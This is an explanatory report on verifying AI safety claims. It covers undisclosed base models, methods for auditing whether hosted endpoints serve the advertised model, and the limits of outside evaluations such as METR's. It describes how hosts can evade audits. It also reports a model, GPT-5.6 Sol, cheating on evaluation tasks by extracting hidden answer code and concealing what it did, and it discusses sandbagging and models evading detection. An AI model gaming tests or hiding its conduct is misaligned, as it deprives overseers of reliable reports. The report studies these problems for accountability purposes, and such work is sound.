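Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Accounts differ on who discovered this. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer called Fynn found the model's identifier within hours by passing Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, which records messages between an application and its server. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees. The model's origin is not disputed. Willison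 (2026) reproduced a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor accessed Kimi through the host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss".

Cursor's technical report then named the base model as Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose it after comparing it with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on coding knowledge, keeping track of edits to a file, and predicting Cursor's own code, and after considering how efficiently each would run. The report describes no safety testing of the base model or of Composer 2, and the launch post mentions none, so Cursor did not pass off Moonshot's testing as its own.

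The omission still mattered for safety, because customers did not know whose tests to look for. Within weeks, outside researchers had evaluated Kimi K2.5. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that they found its capabilities in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A Composer 2 customer who believed that Cursor had built the whole model would have had no reason to read that evaluation.

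Reading it would not have settled the matter either. The Decoder quotes a Cursor employee's estimate that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. After that much further training, Composer 2 could be more or less likely to refuse requests than Kimi K2.5, and the only way to find out would be to test Composer 2 itself. Cursor's next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base, which Cursor disclosed this time, but Handy AI's *Model Drop* noted that it launched without a system card.

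### Can a duty on one company lead another to test less?

If customers and regulators expect the integrator to be responsible for safety, the developer may do less safety work. Benjamin Laufer, who also co-wrote the Hugging Face study, makes this argument in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East. He compares this situation to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but imposes no requirements on their suppliers, who could then relax their own checks.

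The research behind the article is a mathematical model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between a developer and an integrator. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then builds a model with safety level β₀, and the integrator raises it to β₁. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the product's final safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

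Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Integrator's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
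|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Integrator must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, integrator 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the second rule, the developer knows that the integrator must reach 0.49 or leave the market. The integrator can do all the work itself and still make a tiny profit, so the developer stops contributing. The integrator nearly doubles its effort, yet the product is slightly less safe than it would be with no rule. Under the third rule, both companies earn more than before because each can invest knowing that the other must invest too.

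Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, some minimum safety level for the integrator backfires in this way. In the simple version, a minimum can backfire only if it is below the safety level that the companies would have reached anyway.

Several assumptions limit what this result shows about testing. In the model, the companies and the regulator all know exactly how safe the product is, and nobody can make a false claim. Customers pay more for a safer product, which presupposes that they can recognise one. Testing is not a separate choice in the game, so PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* goes beyond the result when it suggests that developers may cut back on third-party audits. The proofs also involve a single integrator, whereas a large developer sells to thousands, often at a listed price per token, and has its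 own reputation to protect. A rule for one kind of integrator might hardly affect that developer's plans. Laufer acknowledges in his article that the model does not measure any existing law.

The game also assumes that an integrator can only add safety, which the fine-tuning experiments contradict. It further assumes that the integrator's safety work can replace the developer's. Where replacing it is expensive, the formulas predict less free-riding, because the developer has to contribute enough to keep the integrator in business. Developers would then have more reason to neglect work that integrators can cheaply take over, such as filtering outputs, than to neglect flaws in the weights that only developers can repair.

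## Is the model being served the one that was tested?

An integrator can name its model correctly, cite the right system card and still be wrong about what its customers are using, because the host chooses which weights to run for each request. The developer may have tested one snapshot and released another. The host may have updated the model without changing its name, or may be serving a cheaper model. Outsiders can look for such mismatches by analysing the answers from an endpoint, the address to which a customer's software sends requests. These methods are inexpensive and some are very sensitive, but most work best on open models, and a host that knows how they work can evade many of them.

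### Testing before the model is final

The tests in a system card may cover several snapshots of a model, as the red teaming of GPT-4o did. The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's o1 system card lists two, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. After the near-final snapshot, OpenAI trained the model further to follow instructions and formats better, and judged that its earlier results still applied. It also warned that scores for the model in use might vary slightly with system updates, the final parameters and the system prompt.

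With this information, a reader can at least consider whether the judgement was reasonable. Training a model to follow instructions better is unlikely to teach it new facts about viruses, but it could make it more likely to follow harmful instructions. Findings about o1's knowledge should therefore carry over better than findings about its refusals.

An older model can also have two sets of official scores under one name. In *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI compares the new model with the latest versions of its earlier models, and warns that their scores may differ slightly from those at launch. For its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a separate card, *GPT-5.6 August Update*, so customers can match the new results to the new version. However, OpenAI runs its deliberately difficult test conversations without system-level safeguards, so those scores describe the model and not the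 service that customers use.

Small differences in the set-up can change a published figure. OpenAI revised some of the scores in its launch post for Astra. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), a spokesperson says that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". The scaffold is the software around the model.

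A company can also release one model as two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks them and is available only to selected partners. A test result for one applies to the other only if it doesn't depend on the safeguards.

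Conversely, two models can contribute to one answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 classed some science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them over to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the service recorded the handover in a separate log event, not in the response. Someone who read only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. The evaluators reported separate results for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and tasks in which Opus 4.8 produced some or all of the response.

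### Updates without a new name

A security report on ordinary software cites a version number or a hash, so anyone can check whether they are running the same code. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name of a hosted model doesn't allow this check, because the host can change the weights, system prompt, filters or hardware behind it. They call a claim "bound" if later readers can use the name to recover the exact system that the claim describes, and "unbound" if they cannot. An unbound claim may still be true of the system that the testers had.

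In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to a training update and reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Changes can also be accidental, as in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

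OpenAI's API has offered a partial remedy, a field called system_fingerprint that is meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values over two months in 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings from one account to six model names. Even the steadiest, a GPT-4o snapshot dated May 2024, returned 37 different values, and the most common one accounted for only 18.8% of its requests. The general name gpt-4.1 returned 223. OpenAI has deprecated the field, and its newer API omits it.

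Given these counts, a customer cannot use the field to confirm that nothing important has changed. The value may also change with the hardware or the serving software, so 37 values under one name do not necessarily mean 37 different models.

### Watching an endpoint for changes

A more direct method is to measure the model's behaviour repeatedly. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones, called log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent endpoints the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded its log probabilities. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because the hardware handles each request alongside others. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log probability over several requests and compared the averages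 from two periods:

S = (1/n) Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens returned, and a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. A large S suggests a change. In laboratory experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices.

The researchers then watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. Nobody outside the companies could confirm the changes. Among the providers the researchers asked, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

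Chauvin and his co-authors found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a dated GPT-4o snapshot for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprint values. The two studies cover different months, and the first study's high threshold would have missed small shifts. Still, the contrast suggests that OpenAI's fingerprint can change many times while the model's behaviour stays much the same.

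The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text. It searches for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. With randomness set to its minimum, the model's reply alternates between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the auditor sees only one of them.

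Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An integrator that had not read the changelog could have gone on citing tests of the old model.

An alarm from either method shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it affects safety. An integrator could treat an alarm as a reason to repeat its safety tests.

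### Comparing an endpoint with a reference model

Monitoring cannot show whether an endpoint served the right model at the start. To check this, an auditor needs a reference, meaning a source of answers from the genuine model. The auditor then uses a two-sample test to check whether the endpoint's answers and the reference answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

Comparing the answers word for word would not work, because models choose tokens partly at random. Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with two open models and 100 prompts, and the hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

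Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead measured how similar the answers were on average. Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If k is that count, x and x′ are reference answers, and y and y′ are answers from the endpoint, the distance between the two distributions is:

MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

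Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions, here the reference answers and the endpoint's answers. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If all three averages were 12, it would be zero. To judge whether 6 could be chance, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times, recalculating the distance each time. If the random groups almost never produce a distance as large as 6, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

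The power of such a test is the share of real differences it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest endpoints it flags. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-made).

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They accepted two common levels of numerical precision as genuine and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, and some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would alter the answers.

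A failure does not prove that the host swapped the model, since quantization or incorrect settings could also cause it. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and says he did the work in his role at Stanford.

### Hosts that try to pass

Cai and his co-authors found several easy ways for a dishonest host to escape detection, such as serving a quantized copy of the model. Classifiers they trained to distinguish quantized models' answers from the originals' were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model who made it revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could often make it give a false identity.

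A provider can also use the substitute for only some requests. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy of a large Llama model and the rest from the original, the two-sample test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. For a smaller model, the test usually failed to detect the quantized copy even when every answer came from it. Gao and colleagues' 77.4% is a median over several models and kinds of change, so it doesn't rule out failures like these.

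A host can also evade an audit by sending questions it recognises from a well-known benchmark to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that reduces this risk by using queries that are hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. The auditor runs the genuine model locally and checks how each answer from the endpoint ranks among the local ones. If the endpoint is serving the genuine model, every rank should be equally likely.

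Cai and colleagues got the strongest evidence available from software by using log probabilities, but the auditor needs the model's weights for comparison, and the host can stop returning the log probabilities.

### Honest hosts that look dishonest

Hosts also choose settings that affect every answer, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and penalties that discourage repetition. Some hosts add a default system prompt. Hosts often don't document these choices, so an auditor who compares an endpoint with only one reference configuration may wrongly accuse an honest host of serving a different model. Statisticians would call the hypothesis that the host is honest a composite null hypothesis, because many different output distributions are consistent with it.

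Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) for this problem. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model but only text from the endpoint, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Run the advertised model locally and calculate how surprising it finds each answer from the endpoint, compared with what would be typical for that model.
2. Adjust the temperature in the calculation until the batch of answers is, on the whole, about as surprising as expected. This absorbs settings that affect all the answers alike.
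3. Count the answers that are still far too surprising, and flag the endpoint if there are more than an honest host would be likely to produce.

The score for one answer is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the expected surprise at that point under the model's probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. An answer counts as atypical if z is above 3. The researchers set the limit on atypical answers by simulating honest hosts with 16 to 19 combinations of settings and using the most lenient result.

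On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest and had ordinary settings, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The researchers then simulated dishonest hosts by replacing 10% of the answers with real answers from other models. With 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of such cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request settings. The results for the advertised model Qwen3.8-27B show where it struggled:

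| Substitute for 10% of answers | Detected, answers up to 30 tokens | Detected, answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller model, same family) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous release was the hardest to detect, and in one case it was almost undetectable at any number of requests tried. This seriously limits checks of safety-testing claims, because a host that mixes an older snapshot with the current one creates a mismatch that such claims can conceal.

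Mei and his co-authors recalibrated adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and Zhu and colleagues' test for the same range of honest settings, and neither test then detected anything at 10% substitution. Mei's team developed a competing method, but their comparison does illustrate how tolerating more kinds of honest behaviour can make a test miss substitution. Too narrow a range causes false alarms. When the researchers left repetition and presence penalties out of their simulations, their test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits.

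The 6.9% figure also excludes ten endpoints with unusual settings. One adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know whether the host swapped the model, but it matters to a customer relying on a safety test, because a new system prompt can change how often a model refuses. Heavily quantized endpoints nearly always passed audits with short answers, so a pass does not show that the host runs the weights at full precision.

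### The shadow-API audit

Fingerprinting finds the known model whose answers most resemble those of the model being served. The auditor sends chosen prompts and compares the answers with a database of known models. LLMmap, a widely used tool, distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight queries.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap to investigate "shadow APIs". These resellers offer closed models such as GPT-5, including in countries where the developer does not sell them, and do not document where they send requests. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. They then compared eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in all, with the developers' official APIs.

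Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, failed the fingerprint check because their answers most resembled those of a different model. On one service, the answers from GPT-4o-mini most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another three endpoints matched the right model but less closely than they should have.

On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three services. The fingerprint still matched Gemini-2.5-flash in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money, though they could not confirm this.

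The researchers take a difference in accuracy, speed or safety to show that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but not to identify the cause. They treat a result as evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then as support rather than proof. They call an endpoint's claim deceptive if the seller advertises one model and the fingerprint matches another, but they do not conclude that the seller intended to deceive.

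Some of the fingerprint results need caution. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official figure. A model of that size should have done much worse, so the substitute may have been a different model. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A host trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that kind of switch.

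To estimate the error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly failed 3% of checks on honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' test wrongly failed 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% rate, fewer than one of the 24 commercial endpoints would fail by mistake. That estimate may be too favourable, because the trial included only three substitutes. The findings also apply only to the three services tested, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity, not to the other 14.

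The divergence matters for safety research whatever its cause. Under one attack that disguises harmful requests, Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A researcher who tested it through a shadow API would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is.

Newer work extends these methods to other kinds of output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) studies whether single-token answers to trivial prompts can identify a model cheaply. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a two-sample test to an agent's choice of tools, a method that would suit a product like the clinic's assistant. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) relies on a trusted auditor who holds secret verification material and examines the reasoning summaries that users can see.

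### How many queries an audit needs

A simple formula gives a best case. Suppose that a host uses a substitute for a share ρ of its answers, and that the auditor's check exposes each substituted answer with probability d. Each query then exposes the host with probability ρd, and the chance that at least one of N queries does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − ρd)ᴺ

If the host substitutes 5% of answers (ρ = 0.05) and the check exposes one in five of them (d = 0.2), each query has a 1% chance of exposing a substitution. With 300 queries, the chance of exposing at least one is P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the host substitutes only 1% of answers, the same 300 queries have about a 45% chance, and the auditor needs roughly 1,500 queries to reach 95%.

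The formula assumes the host chooses which model to use at random for every query. If it assigned 5% of its customers permanently to the substitute, an auditor with one account would have at most a 5% chance of detecting it, however many queries they sent. The formula also assumes the host cannot recognise the audit. A host that spotted half of the 300 queries and answered those with the genuine model would cut the chance of detection from 95% to 78%.

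The least realistic assumption is that genuine answers never look suspicious. If 1% of them did, an honest host would produce at least one suspicious answer in 95% of audits, the same rate the formula gives for exposing a dishonest host. The auditor would have to count suspicious answers instead, expecting about three from the honest host and six from the dishonest one, and chance could hide a difference that small. API-TAIL allows between five and eight atypical answers out of 200, depending on the model and request settings, before it flags an endpoint, which is one reason it misses some substitutions.

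### Why closed models are harder to check

Anyone can download an open model and use it as the reference. A closed model's weights are private, so outside auditors can't use API-TAIL or Zhu and colleagues' test, which both require running the model. They can still use a two-sample test, which requires only answers, to compare a reseller or cloud host with the developer's official endpoint, as Zhang and colleagues did for the shadow APIs.

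That comparison can show that a host differs from the developer's service, but not that the developer's service runs the snapshot the experts tested. If the developer replaced the model everywhere after the test, the host and the official endpoint would still match.

Testers could reduce this problem by saving reference answers during testing. If the experts who attacked the clinic's model in March had stored several hundred answers to ordinary prompts, along with the settings, the integrator could later send the same prompts to the host and compare the answers. A match would be good evidence against a large change, but the comparison could miss a small one. The method is also limited because outside evaluators don't always receive the final snapshot.

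The clinic could not make the comparison itself, because its messages reach the model only with the integrator's system prompt attached, which alters the answers. It would have to ask the integrator to run the test. A report from secure hardware of which model it has loaded would be more direct evidence, but only the host can provide that.

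## What can an outside evaluator confirm, and what does it take on trust?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests or reviews a system and is separate from its developer, host and integrator. The developer of a closed model may give an evaluator more access than customers get, including early snapshots, private test results or even desks in its offices. The evaluator can run its own tests and confirm how the model behaved in them. It usually has to take the developer's word for how the company trained the model, what the company's internal tests found and whether customers will use the same snapshot.

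### What outside testers do

The three kinds of outside work that OpenAI separates from red teaming (independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing) each leave something different unchecked.

Outside teams evaluated GPT-5 in areas such as long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI gave them early snapshots and some of its own results. Several teams could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it recognises a test. The teams could report first-hand how those snapshots behaved, but not whether the released model behaved the same way.

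Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with open weights, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Its staff did the fine-tuning themselves because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and skills to do so. In a methodology review lasting several weeks, OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and records of the test runs. It changed the final process in response to their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. One reviewer, METR, published its own summary in October 2025.

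A methodology review can confirm that a test was well designed, but not that the staff ran it as described. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges that these reviews miss errors that emerge only during testing. Anthropic, for example, reported that some of its 2026 evaluations ran on machines that were described as offline but were online. A reviewer who read only the description would have had no reason to doubt it.

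For expert probing, OpenAI asked biology experts to invent scenarios for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and to score how much the model would help someone like them compared with a novice. Their scores are informed opinions about what the model can do. The scores provide little evidence about the product's safeguards, because the experts used a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one.

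| Kind of work | What the outsiders can confirm | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | How the supplied snapshot behaved in their tests | That customers get the same snapshot |
| Methodology review | That the test design supports the conclusion | That the developer ran the test as described |
| Expert probing | How useful specialists found one version | That this version resembles the product in the ways that matter |

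The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. In "confirmation", evaluators check the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or following its argument from results to conclusion. In "robustness" assessments, they examine the same safety claims with different methods. In "supplementation", they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and the Forum describes this as less concerned with evaluating safety claims. A company could truthfully say that outside experts took part in its testing even if they only served as extra staff and nobody checked its conclusions.

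Outside assessors can try to confirm a result by repeating the test, but this is difficult. According to the Forum, they may need an almost identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and results will still vary because of the model's randomness. More often, assessors repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

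Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading developer deserves. At each level, the auditors see more of the company and rely less on its word:

1. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors called this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all frontier developers.
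2. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to non-public information and depend less on the company's statements. They can assess risks across the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
3. At AAL-3, auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of the company's relevant systems, processes and risks. This level is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
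4. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them in any way that matters to their findings. This is not yet feasible either.

In the clinic's case, an AAL-1 auditor could read the developer's records of the March red teaming and might speak to the people who ran it. But if the developer had withheld the records of a second, more alarming test, the auditor might never learn of it. According to the paper, no audit available in early 2026 could rule out that kind of deception.

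The access the paper proposes includes a model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. A company could protect its secrets by showing some material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate models and might get more work if developers adopted the proposal.

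### METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it took its own measurements and relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for matters it could not test itself. A checklist like this still requires trust, but it puts the company's statements on record, so someone could later find one to be false.

METR clearly identifies the system it tested in its account of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It says OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests a model without its usual safeguards. METR used both through an API and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex software and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

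Even with the right snapshot, METR could not get a reliable result. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how it counted those attempts:

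| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A customer who read only "METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol" would not know that this conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's own results.

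METR also had to rely on OpenAI for evidence of the model's misbehaviour inside the company. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done. METR found this reassuring, because a company that detects and reports obvious misbehaviour would probably notice worse. But if future models seemed to misbehave less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It wrote that a traditional test before release cannot settle whether they had, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

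OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. Both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, not to vet safety conclusions, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR considered the arrangement an excellent step forward but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

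### Reviewing a company's own risk report

An evaluator can also assess a developer's written argument that its models are safe. Anthropic makes such arguments in its risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them.

In May 2026, METR (2026) released an original and an updated review of the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI could automate research. The updated review anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, and METR promised to revise its opinion if any other changes affected it. A reader without both versions might compare METR's opinion with the wrong edition of the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark each conclusion influenced by non-public evidence, which included answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of an internal review.

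In October, METR reviewed a different section, on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

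The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader can therefore learn something important just by comparing a company's internal documents with its published ones. But METR ran no tests for this review, so it could not have discovered a problem that Anthropic missed or left out of both versions.

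Outside evaluators can find flaws by testing a company's safeguards directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did similar work at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws they found that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified the repairs, so readers have to take the repairs on trust.

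### Evaluators with company laptops

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. It gave two reasons. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It also wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

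Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that six METR employees received laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company cannot veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

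This looks like a move from AAL-1 towards AAL-2, in Brundage and colleagues' terms. An evaluator working inside the company can ask about documents it was not given and hear from staff who disagree with the official account. But access alone doesn't make an assessment reliable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

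Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. But bank examiners have the authority of the state, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The blogger SE Gyges had made this objection a month earlier, when Anthropic first proposed the idea. Gyges's post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

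### The redactions of 5 November

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This was METR's most detailed work at Anthropic so far, though it did not test a product. The speedup matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. The study shows how much readers must take on trust even when an evaluator has unusually good access.

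According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the project over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff for information about them.

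Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a composite benchmark score that had grown at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable methods of analysis gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

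METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could publish their highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader can therefore see roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

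Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

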